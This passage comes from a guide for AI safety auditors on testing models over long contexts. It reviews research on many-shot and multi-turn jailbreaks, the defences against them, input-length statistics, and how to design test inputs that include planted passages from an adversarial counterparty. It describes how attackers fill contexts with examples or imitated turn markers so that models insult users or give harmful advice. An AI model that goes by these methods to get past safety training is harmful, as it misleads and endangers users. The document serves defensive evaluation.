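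Long answers widen the gap further, because the formula gives the probability of one exact answer. In Anil and colleagues' tests on insults, the averages were around 100 nats or more, which would convert to a probability of practically zero. Yet with enough shots the model insulted users almost every time, counting insults in any wording. The conversion in the table is a reasonable guide only for one-word answers such as yes or no.

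For these reasons an auditor should report success rates and use log-probabilities to look for an underlying trend. Some services don't provide log-probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of part of their study. Without log-probabilities, an auditor can only count failures, which takes far more trials when failures are rare.

### What the defences changed

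In the formula, a defence can raise C, lower α or raise K. Raising C only increases the number of shots an attack needs. In the illustrative example, doubling C quadruples the shots needed to reach any given success rate, so the attack reaches 22% at 2,048 shots instead of 512. At 125 tokens each, those 2,048 shots take up 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of a million-token window. Lowering α to nearly zero would stop extra shots from helping, and raising K would cap the success rate however long the input became.

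Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C and left α almost unchanged. They then trained models on many-shot inputs of up to ten shots, paired with harmless replies, and tested them with up to about 30. The models became much less likely to misbehave when there were few or no examples, but additional shots weakened this protection at the same rate as before. K did not change noticeably. Anil and colleagues note that capping input length would also work but would make the models less useful. A later section discusses what such limits mean for an auditor.

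Changing the prompt worked better in one case. On requests involving deception, a 205-shot input succeeded 61% of the time. Placing examples of refusals before the input reduced this only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after the input reduced it to 2%. The 2% applies only to a configuration that includes the warning, and the result comes from one category of harm on a model from 2023. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use.

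Ackerman and Panickssery challenged the finding that training can't change the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 inputs, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot inputs followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. They also tested having the operator remove from the user's text the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Because people can imitate those markers, half of the many-shot training inputs used imitations.

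The slope did change, and on three of the four test sets the trained model no longer became more likely to misbehave as the number of shots grew. On the fourth it still did, but about half as steeply as the original model with cleaned inputs. At 48 shots, two AI graders judged 54% and 56% of the original model's answers to one set of harmful questions appropriate, compared with 98% from both graders after training. On the insults set, the figure rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and still learned the task with ones and zeros. The main drawback was in style, since graders comparing answers to ordinary conversations side by side preferred the original model's.

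Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the imitated markers in their training data, but the range of shot counts may matter as much. They trained their model on inputs with eight to 49 shots, or up to 65 for insults, and tested it with at most 48. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested at up to three times that number. The two results are compatible if training flattens the curve over the lengths it covers and has little effect at greater lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the trend could resume at greater lengths, though they suspect that training on longer inputs would fix it.

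They project that failures on the set of harmful questions where the slope survived would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected failures would fall well within the range that models of this family accept. When a developer says it has trained a model to resist many-shot manipulation, an auditor should ask for the largest number of shots in the training data and test beyond it.

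Reasoning before answering may help too. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many-shot attacks on mathematical problems while varying how much computation the model used to answer. For an attack of any fixed size, the success rate tended to zero as computation increased, although in some cases it rose first. Fu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-oss-120b was much safer at high reasoning effort. An auditor who runs many-shot tests only at the highest effort setting therefore learns little about the lower settings that many customers will use.

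### Number of examples or sheer length

In Anil and colleagues' curves, each additional shot also makes the input longer, so either change could be affecting the model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues argue that total length matters more than the number of shots, and report that vulnerability can rise, fall and rise again as the context grows. They studied open models from 2024, and newer evidence does not fit their conclusion well. Nearly all the models that Fu and colleagues tested still handled explicitly stated harmful requests safely amid 64,000 tokens of text from books. If length alone were enough to make models less safe, most of them should have done worse. Gemini 3 Flash did do worse, so the effect of length may differ between models.

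An auditor can determine whether a particular system's failures depend on the number of shots or on total context length by testing four conditions: a small and a large number of shots, each at a short and a long total length, with harmless text filling the remaining space. If failures increase with the number of shots, the auditor should concentrate on the parts of the context where somebody could place examples. If they increase with length, any long document is a concern, even one not meant as an attack.

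The possible rise, fall and rise also makes it risky to use the common shortcut of testing at the maximum length and assuming that everything shorter is safer. Both formulas above describe curves that only go up, so an auditor who relies on either could miss a peak in the middle.

### Evidence from newer models

The best recent evidence is on a related effect, in which examples of bad behaviour on one subject change a model's answers on others. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of reckless financial or sporting advice in the context and then asked unrelated questions. In one answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. The model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the reckless advice appeared as excerpts from documents, and about 30 percentage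 points more often when it appeared as an assistant's replies.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, with 10.9% misaligned answers after the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each of these models in each condition. No failures in 32 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The test also doesn't measure compliance with harmful requests, so a model that passes it could still fail an older kind of many-shot test.

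The effect shrank in Gemini as the number of examples grew. With financial advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 40.6% at two examples, 39.7% at eight, 27.4% at 16 and 7.8% at 64. Refusals became more common in the longer contexts. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this comparison, so the decline might be due to the particular examples added rather than their number. An auditor who tested only at 64 examples would have reported about a fifth of the rate at two.

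The position of the examples also mattered. Liu and colleagues placed the same financial advice either in the conversation history, as the assistant's earlier replies, or in a tool's output, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time with the conversation history and 44.8% with the tool output, while Grok did so 35.2% and 1.0% of the time. A Grok-based agent that reads web pages may therefore be much less exposed than the same model behind an API whose callers write the whole conversation, but the difference in position gives Gemini little protection.

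When Liu and colleagues added an operator system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40.0% and 56.2% to none in 105 trials in each of four conditions. This supports the earlier result about written warnings, but they tested only fixed inputs, not an attacker who adapts to the message, so the result does not show how long such a defence would last.

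None of this gives an auditor a many-shot curve for a current flagship model. A limited search of system cards published in 2026 (developers' reports on a model's safety tests at release), mainly Anthropic's, found no many-shot results, though other developers' cards may contain some. Developers are better placed than outside auditors to produce these curves because they can read their models' log-probabilities directly. An auditor should ask for the success rate and average log-probability at each number of shots, along with the length in tokens, the position of the examples in the context and the reasoning setting.

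## Deciding how long the test inputs must be

An auditor who draws a failure curve like those in the previous section has to decide how far to extend it. Many deployed systems never accept enough text to fill the context window, so testing up to its full length is often unnecessary, but the operator's logs often leave out longer inputs that the system allows and nobody has tried yet. The auditor can choose a range in four steps.

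1. Describe who will use the system, for what, and how they might foreseeably misuse it.
2. Measure or estimate how long inputs are in that use.
3. Work out the longest reachable input from the system's settings.
4. Record who can write into each part of that input.

### Turning the intended use into lengths

A description such as "reviews contracts" implies no particular length. "Reviews supplier agreements and their annexes, one deal at a time, for the in-house legal team" does, because the auditor can ask how long the largest deal file is. Foreseeable misuse belongs in the description too, and it need not be malicious. A lawyer might paste in a whole email archive to avoid searching for one message, and customers might treat a shop's assistant as a free general chatbot. (Some laws define "intended purpose" in their own way, which matters when the auditor writes the certificate.)

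The description should also cover how documents reach the model. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a benchmark built on credit, partnership and share-purchase agreements, includes modes that search the documents and pass only a limited amount of text to the answering model. Two products advertised as handling 400,000-token agreements could therefore differ, with one giving its model all 400,000 tokens and the other only 10,000.

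### How long real inputs are

The auditor needs the median, 95th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum request length from the logs. The operator can supply these without handing over customers' text. The records published with *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cover 1.48 billion requests, and those published with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) cover 6.12 billion. Both sets include token counts but no prompts.

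A product that hasn't launched has no logs, so the auditor has to use figures from a similar one, and the choice of product greatly affects those figures. *Denoising Surface* (2026) gives a median prompt of 42 tokens in two public collections of chat conversations. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. At each call to the model, the agents typically re-read more than 100,000 tokens of earlier context. The figures in *State of AI* (2026), which covers requests sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, fall in between.

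| Kind of use | Typical input, in tokens | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat collections (*Denoising Surface*) | Median 42 | Means of 100 and 208, pulled up by a few long prompts |
| API platform hosting thousands of models (Nixon and colleagues) | Median in the thousands | Inputs range up to about 100,000, with a tail of very long ones |
| OpenRouter (*State of AI*) | Average rose from about 1,500 to over 6,000 | Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 |
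| Codex, earlier context per step (Zhu and colleagues) | Median 115,584 | 99th percentile 231,040 |
| Claude Code, earlier context per step (Zhu and colleagues) | Median 126,180 | 99th percentile 918,111 |

A percentile cutoff can leave out much long use, depending on what the auditor counts. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined one day of production traffic in which requests longer than 32,000 tokens made up only 4% to 8% of requests but 32% to 54% of input tokens. Sessions are even more uneven. The median session in the coding data contained a single user request, but the busiest 1%, about 42 sessions, each contained at least 1,107 steps that the agent took on its own after a tool returned a result. Those sessions account for at least a seventh of all such steps. An auditor who ranked sessions by the number of these steps and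 stopped at the 99th percentile would miss all of those sessions.

Logged contexts also can't exceed the limit the system had at the time. Only six of the 216,823 Codex steps re-read more than 256,000 tokens, compared with nearly a quarter of Claude Code's steps. That probably reflects Codex's shorter context limit more than its users' needs. OpenAI has since raised the default context in Codex, so these logs, which end in June, are a poor guide to current sessions. Researchers sometimes exclude the longest requests, too. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports a 99th percentile of 3,264 tokens for prompts in ShareGPT, one of the two chat collections above, but only after dropping every request whose prompt and answer together exceeded 16,384 tokens.

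Short measurement periods can also mislead. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median input length stayed broadly stable for a year, but users who joined later tended to send longer inputs. An auditor should ask for several months of logs and look at recent users separately.

Even accurate percentiles are a poor guide to the maximum input length. *ServeGen* (2025) found that input lengths in general-purpose services fit a mixture of log-normal and Pareto distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. In a Pareto tail, the share of inputs longer than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−a), where a is a constant. If the 99th percentile is 10,000 tokens and a is 1.5, then out of a million requests, 10,000 exceed 10,000 tokens, about 316 exceed 100,000, and about 12 exceed 900,000. Operators of a busy service can therefore expect some inputs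 to reach whatever limit they set, even if the 99th percentile is only 1% of the context window.

### Finding the longest reachable input

The longest reachable input is the smaller of the system's input limit and the total that all parts of the context can hold. The auditor can usually work out that total from four settings.

- **Upload size.** Products often state this in megabytes, which may not limit tokens at all. At four characters per token, a 10-megabyte plain text file holds about 2.5 million tokens, more than twice a million-token window.
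- **History.** The auditor needs to know how many earlier messages the system keeps and how long each can be.
- **Retrieval.** The maximum is the number of passages the search returns multiplied by the length of each.
- **Truncation.** When the total exceeds the limit, a system may reject the request, drop the oldest messages, cut the documents or write a summary.

Truncation can also spoil a test. *Gavel* (2026), a benchmark of legal case summaries, shortens inputs that exceed a model's limit by removing text from the end of each document. If an auditor placed a harmful passage on the last page of such a document, it might be cut, and the grader would count the model's answer as safe. A system that drops the oldest text could instead lose the operator's instructions once a conversation grows long enough.

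Settings documents can be wrong, so the auditor should check the figure by experiment. One way is to send harmless inputs of increasing length, with one unusual word at the start and another at the end, and ask the system to repeat both. The practical limit is the length at which the system leaves out a word or the request fails. The auditor has to repeat this test for every route into the system, because a limit that only the web page enforces does not stop someone who sends requests directly to the server.

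For each person who can write into the context, auditors need to know how much text that person can add and how long the whole context can be. A customer might control 24,000 tokens of a 32,000-token input, so testing that case means filling most of the input with hostile text. The owner of a web page might control only 10,000 tokens, but those could sit in an agent's context of 900,000, so testing that case means hiding a short hostile passage in a very long input.

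### Why drift and manipulation need different ranges

Suppose the auditor tests lengths up to T and finds a failure rate of p, weighted by how often each length occurs. Let u be the share of use that is longer than T, and q the unknown failure rate there. The failure rate over all use is

(1 − u)·p + u·q

Because q lies between 0 and 1, the untested lengths can add at most u to the overall failure rate. If T is the 99th percentile, u is 1%, and with p at 0.5% the overall failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1.5%. That is low enough to certify 98% safety in ordinary use, but not 99%. For accidental drift, then, test effort can follow the usage distribution, with most trials at common lengths and none where the remaining share of use is too small to affect the certificate. That share must be counted in the units that can fail, which for an agent that acts at every step are steps rather than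 sessions.

Deliberate manipulation has no such bound, because an attacker can choose the length at which the system fails most often, however small u is. The power law for many-shot manipulation suggests that failures are often most frequent at the longest inputs. Tests for manipulation therefore have to include the longest reachable input and enough shorter ones to catch a peak at an intermediate length.

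The second rule still applies to an in-house tool used by loyal staff if the tool reads web pages, incoming email or documents from the other side of a negotiation.

### Three positions on coverage

One option is to test every system across its whole advertised window. The certificate would then remain valid after most changes to the operator's limits, such as the one OpenAI made to Codex, and the auditor would not have to argue about what users might do. This is feasible, at least for simple tasks. Chroma tested 18 models across their maximum windows, using eight input lengths and 11 positions of the key sentence, in 194,480 calls. Long inputs alone need not make an audit expensive. Zhu and colleagues list a price of $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, so 100 single-input trials at 900,000 tokens would cost $450, before any surcharge for long prompts.

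Testing the whole window wastes effort when the deployed system accepts far less. If an assistant takes 32,000 tokens and runs on a million-token model, users can't reach 97% of the window. That effort would be better used on more trials and more kinds of text at lengths people can use. Results may also mean little at lengths where the model fails even at harmless tasks, as Grok 4 Fast did at a tenth of its advertised window. Testing the full window also doesn't cover a session that continues through compaction.

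Another approach is to test only the input lengths that people actually use. For the buyer of a trusted internal tool, this gives the most useful number, because the trials cover the lengths at which staff will encounter failures, and the bound above shows how little other lengths can add to the overall risk. The approach fails for any system that strangers can write into. It also fails when the usage logs were recorded under an old length limit, when the length percentiles are measured in the wrong unit, or when people change their habits after the certificate is issued. For example, users may try 200-page files once they find that a tool works well on 20-page files.

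The remaining option is for the auditor to test up to the longest length they can afford and for the operator to enforce that length as a technical limit on the system. Cost is a constraint in this field, and was one reason Hadeliya and colleagues cut short their harmless-task runs of GPT-5. The limit keeps users from reaching untested lengths, which testing alone cannot do. It is also easier to check. If the limit is 40,000 tokens, for example, confirming that the server rejects an input of 40,001 tokens is far easier than showing that the model would handle it safely.

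A context limit also prevents the operator from using the system for tasks that need longer inputs, and the operator may come under pressure to raise the limit once the audit ends. Even a moderate limit can be too high. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that many-shot inputs would start to work on their specially trained model at about 32,000 tokens.

Users can also get round a limit by splitting work across sessions. If every session starts empty, splitting doesn't help someone who needs hundreds of examples in one context. If the system has a memory, or a user pastes a summary from one session into the next, the earlier text can influence the later session without counting towards the limit. A user can also divide a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. Length tests don't catch this, so the operator has to compare sessions to find it. For agents, a shorter context can replace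 one risk with another, because it may lead to more frequent compaction. Compaction occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, a difference Zhu and colleagues consider consistent with Codex's shorter context.

For systems open to outsiders, limiting the context length is the best choice wherever the job can be done within the limit, because testing up to the limit then satisfies the rule for manipulation with the least work. If the job needs the full window, the auditor has to test the full window. Testing only the range of use is enough when nobody untrusted can write into the context, which is becoming rare.

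### Three deployments

The settings in this table and the usage figures for the first two systems are invented. The agent's usage figures come from Claude Code's usage in the coding data above.

| | Customer-service assistant | Contract reviewer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reachable input | 32,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens | 950,000 tokens, where compaction begins |
| Median input | 8,500 | 9,000 | 126,000 |
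| 99th percentile | 15,000 | 190,000 | 918,000 |
| Who could attack it | Any customer | The other party to a contract | Authors of web pages and outside code |
| Cost of reading 100 test inputs once at the longest length, at $5 per million tokens | $16 | $200 | $475 |

**The customer-service assistant** has 3,000 tokens of instructions and retrieves up to 5,000 tokens of help articles, which leaves 24,000 for the conversation. The median of 42 tokens in public chat data would underestimate its inputs, since the instructions and articles alone can total 8,000. The auditor can concentrate drift tests on lengths between 8,000 and 15,000 tokens, but must run manipulation tests up to 32,000, because any customer can fill the remaining 24,000 tokens with about 190 examples of 125 tokens each. Testing 100 inputs costs $16, so the auditor has no reason to stop at a shorter length.

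The certificate should depend on the assistant's input limit, not on the underlying model's context window, and the auditor should confirm that the server enforces that limit. If the assistant drops old messages to stay under 32,000 tokens, a conversation can continue for days, so the auditor also has to check that the assistant's instructions stay in the context.

For **the contract reviewer**, ordinary and extreme documents can differ greatly in length. The longest of 93 contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had 6,267 words, or about 8,400 tokens. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a collection of legal and government texts, has a median document length of 1,855 tokens, and only 0.5% of its documents reach 100,000. For its UK legislation alone, the median is 2,493 tokens, but 10.1% of documents reach 100,000. The project counts tokens with a tokenizer designed for legal text,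 so a general model would probably need more tokens for the same documents. Adelson and Nyarko (2025) found in *The Material Contracts Corpus* that contracts filed with the US securities regulator grew longer between 2000 and 2023, so a company's old files would understate the length of what the reviewer will have to read.

Even if the firm's own lawyers are trustworthy, the other side's lawyers write much of the text and can gain from what the reviewer overlooks. They can add annexes until the file reaches 400,000 tokens, about 600 pages, so the auditor should test for manipulation up to that length, even though 99% of jobs are under 190,000 tokens. For drift, the 1% of jobs above 190,000 tokens could add at most one percentage point to the failure rate, but they are likely to be the firm's largest deals. If a mistake on one of them would cost far more than usual, the auditor should give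 that mistake more weight.

Limiting the reviewer to 100,000 tokens would make testing cheaper but defeat the reviewer's purpose for those deals. Staff would split a 900,000-token set of deal documents into nine uploads instead of three, and in either case the auditor must check whether notes from one upload carry over to the next. If they do, a single upload at the maximum length is not the worst case, and the tests should include a series of uploads.

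The coding agent is used across almost its entire context window. Its drift and manipulation tests therefore cover the same range of lengths, from a few thousand tokens to 950,000, but with different content.

The $475 in the table covers only one step per trial. A job of 16 steps, about the median in the coding data, re-reads the context at each step. If re-reading earlier context costs a tenth of the normal price, as it does at the GPT-5.5 rates that Zhu and colleagues used, one job at 950,000 tokens costs about $12 and 100 jobs cost about $1,200. At full price for every step, 100 jobs would cost $7,600.

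If the agent's tool returns at most 25,000 tokens per read, a stranger who writes one file in an outside code package controls less than 3% of a full window after one read. But the agent may then read the rest of the file or other files by the same author. The auditor should test short hostile passages at several points in a long context, as well as longer stretches that an author could build up over repeated reads.

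If compaction shrinks the agent's context from 950,000 tokens to 50,000 each time, the agent has taken in 2.75 million tokens by the third compaction. In the coding data, sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7. A length range for single inputs therefore covers only part of what this agent takes in, so the auditor also has to set a range for session length.

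## Building test inputs that resemble real use

A 400,000-token test input for the contract reviewer needs about 300,000 words around a request that may be one sentence long. The auditor has to decide where those words come from, how they relate to the request, where the request sits, and whether the text comes as one document or over many turns of conversation. Each choice can change the measured safety rate, as the filler experiments showed. A bad choice can also let the model recognize that it is being tested.

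### Where the surrounding text comes from

The most realistic test inputs come from the system's own logs, with personal data removed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers compared the counts with what happened after release. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the actual rate would typically be between 7 and 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21.

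The replies already in a log come from an older model, which could distort the replay. Williams and colleagues found that this mattered less than differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The bigger problem for an audit of long contexts is that OpenAI's replayed logs exclude conversations with file attachments and traffic from the API, Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise, which probably contain most very long inputs. An auditor who copied the method for the contract reviewer would have to add attachments first, since they make up nearly all of its input. Replayed logs also miss rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

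Outside auditors rarely get logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified the better behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not test whether a public collection works for agents.

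Public documents are long and cheap, and another auditor can repeat the test with the same files. But they are usually finished texts, while real uploads include drafts, scans, comments and several versions of the same annex. They may also be in the model's training data.

Model-written text can be any length and on any subject, and it raises no privacy problem, but other models often recognise it as model-written. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, combine it with real data. They cut a real coding session partway through and have a model write what the user and the tools do next, so the model only has to maintain a setting that is already realistic.

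Random tokens let the auditor set an exact input length, and they carry no meaning that could provoke a refusal, so if safety changes as more are added, the subject matter can't be the reason. But users of a legal tool don't send it 400,000 random tokens, and a model may refuse such input because it makes no sense. Random tokens are therefore useful as a control alongside realistic text but are a poor basis for certification.

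### How the text relates to the request, and where the request sits

The surrounding text can be unrelated to the request, on the same subject, or the material that the request is about. Unrelated text is usually the easiest to produce, but for most models it is also the least demanding test. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, safety fell most when an instruction came with the document it was written for. This pairing is nearly always present in document tools, because people ask about the files they upload. However, relevant text makes grading harder. An answer that repeats an attack method from a security report to explain the defence is safe, but a grader who hasn't seen the report may mark it unsafe.

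Filler after the task did more damage than filler before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to connect an instruction with work it does a hundred thousand tokens later, which it has rarely practised in training. The auditor should start with the placements the product can produce. If a document tool always puts the user's question after the files, a test with the question first uses an input no user can create. In an open chat box, users can put the question before or after the files.

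Lu and colleagues required a safe answer in both placements. This rule can never give a higher figure than the average of the safe-answer rates for the two placements. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests get a safe answer when the request comes first and 80 when it comes last. The average is 85%. Under the rule, the figure is 80% if all ten requests that fail in the first placement also fail in the last, and 70% if no request fails in both. The two methods agree only when exactly the same requests fail in both placements.

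The average estimates how often users get a safe answer if the two placements are equally common. It suits accidental drift, with each placement weighted by how often it occurs in real use. The stricter rule gives the share of requests that would stay safe if someone tried both placements, which is closer to what an auditor needs for deliberate manipulation. It also gets harsher with each added placement. A model that is 95% safe in each of five placements would score 77% if failures were independent. A certificate that uses this rule therefore has to include the number of placements, just as an attack success rate has to be reported with the number of tries.

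### Pairs that differ only in length

An auditor who tests 100 requests in short inputs and a different 100 in long ones can't tell whether a lower score comes from the length or from harder requests. Testing the same requests at both lengths solves this. The easiest way is to write the longest input first and remove surrounding text to make the shorter ones, keeping the request, the passage it depends on, the model's settings and the grader the same. The short version has to keep enough of the document for the request to make sense. The short condition in Lu and colleagues' study didn't meet this requirement because it included only the instruction and no document.

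Suppose 100 such pairs come out as follows.

| Short version | Long version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 82 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 12 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 3 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 |

The safety rate falls from 94% on the short versions to 85% on the long ones, and only the 15 pairs whose results changed provide evidence about the effect of length. Some of those results would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same input differently on two runs. Running the short versions twice estimates how many.

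Even in a well-made pair of short and long test inputs, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the long one, an effect called dilution. A 2,000-token passage is 22% of a 9,000-token input but 0.5% of a 400,000-token one. To keep the share constant, the auditor would need about 89,000 tokens of harmful text in the longer input. Whether to keep the passage's length or its share constant depends on how much of the context an attacker can write.

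The other difference is the distance between the passage and the question. Text inserted between them increases both the length and the distance, while text placed ahead of both increases only the length. An auditor who always inserts text in the same place may mistake an effect of distance for an effect of length.

### Long conversations

A 50,000-token conversation is a different test from a 50,000-token document because it includes the model's own earlier answers, and the user can react to them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites earlier research in which task performance dropped by an average of 39% when instructions arrived over several turns. To separate the effects of turns and length, the auditor can deliver the same text once in a single message and once spread over a conversation.

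Replaying real conversations is the most realistic way to supply the user's side of a test. *EUDAIMONIA* uses WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. Such a set is good for finding failures, but it can't give a failure rate, because every conversation in it has already gone wrong once. It also can't show how a system behaves at turn 50.

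A scripted conversation can be any length, but it doesn't adapt to the model's replies. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 profiles of fictional psychiatric patients and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A separate judge stopped a conversation as soon as the model crossed a line set out in the profile, most often by promising that everything would certainly be fine. The first violation came after 9.21 turns on average when the simulated patient followed a pre-planned escalation, and after 4.64 when it adapted to each reply. The overall rates of violation were similar, so a 20-turn test would have led to much the same certification result with either method. A test that stopped at turn six would have made the models look far safer with the scripted patient than with the adaptive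 one.

The conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* run to 51 answers, longer than those in most multi-turn safety tests. The study covers three open-weight models with up to 26 billion parameters. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A safety classifier labelled every answer. It rated 85% to 100% of first answers safe, depending on the model and the goal, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth answers and 15% to 44% of 51st answers.

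Llama-3.2-3B fell from 100% to 43% on the medical goal by the sixth answer and to 22% by the 51st, so a six-answer test would have caught about three quarters of the drop. According to the same classifier, the user's messages became milder as the conversations went on, while the answers kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history was making the answers worse, though the classifier may have missed requests that had become indirect. The percentages shouldn't be carried over to other systems, because the test covered only two goals and small models, and no human checked the labels. Few real users press the same harmful request 50 times, so the result applies more to determined misuse than to drift.

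### OpenAI's claims about long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI described no test and gave no failure rate or length at which the problem starts, so an auditor can't use the admission to set a test length.

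Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress, estimating that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of challenging long conversations. OpenAI had built the set from real-world scenarios, choosing ones that were likely to cause failures. The text of the post doesn't give the number of conversations, their length, or what counted as reliable. If 95% is the rate for each reply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no failures. A 95% rate for whole conversations would be a much stronger result.

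OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, contains test results in 13 categories of disallowed content but none for long conversations, so it doesn't support the 95% figure. The post does give the size of a different test, which used more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model gave the desired response 91% of the time. Because the two tests used different cases, comparing their results can't show that long conversations are safer.

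OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers risk that becomes clear only when an earlier message changes the meaning of a later request. The company ran internal tests on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, the rate improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

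OpenAI published no starting rates, conversation lengths or numbers of test cases, and did not say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. No rate can exceed 100%, so the rate before the update was at most 67% if the gain of 50% was relative, and at most 50% if it was in points. Either way, the earlier model failed at least a third of these cases, seven months after the claim of over 95% reliability on a different set. (If OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, this calculation doesn't apply.) The choice of long conversations probably affects the result as much as the model does.

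The improvement across conversations relies partly on safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. An auditor who tests the same model through the API, or starts every test in a new account, may be testing a system without these summaries.

### Cisco's comparison

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the network company Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, compares single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. It used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The results are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

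| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The models rank differently on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 looks about twelve times safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but three times worse on multi-turn attacks. For eight of the 15 models, the single-prompt and multi-turn failure rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Settings also mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88.30% of multi-turn attacks with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on.

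Nova's result suggests that the tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who can open with the same prompts and then keep trying should do at least as well as one who gets a single try. The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks probably differ enough in content that the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of conversation length. The 6,986 attacks come from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, so the sample is smaller than the attack count suggests. Conley and Chang tested base models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, and newer versions have since replaced several of those models.

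In a post about the study, Cisco concludes that buyers need protection outside the model and names its own product, which is a reason to want independent replication, especially of the exact percentages. The academic studies support the general finding that a good score on single prompts doesn't guarantee a good score over many turns.

### A test set for the contract reviewer

The test lengths are the contract reviewer's median input (9,000 tokens), 99th percentile (190,000) and longest reachable input (400,000). The auditor first draws text from the firm's own closed deals, because they contain the drafts, side letters and duplicate annexes that the reviewer will have to process. The auditor replaces real names, prices and account numbers with invented ones that stay consistent throughout a file. If the firm has too few large deals, the auditor can add publicly filed contracts with their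 annexes.

Each case combines a deal file with one problem that the reviewer should handle safely. There are three kinds:

- a user openly asks for something improper, such as backdating a signature page;
- two clauses in different annexes conflict in a dangerous way, for example when one requires a safety inspection and the other lets the supplier ship before it, and nobody points this out;
- the other party has planted a passage meant to influence the review.

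Every case also needs a matching harmless version as a control. The table shows the versions of one planted-passage case. The user's question comes last in all of them because this product puts it there.

| Version | Length | Surrounding text | Passage | Compare with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | Nearby pages of the same agreement | Halfway | | |
| B | 190,000 | A plus annexes from the same deal | Halfway | A | Length |
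| C | 400,000 | B plus further annexes | Halfway | A and B | Length |
| D | 400,000 | A plus contracts from unrelated deals | Halfway | C | Related or unrelated text |
| E | 400,000 | Same as C | First page | C | Position |
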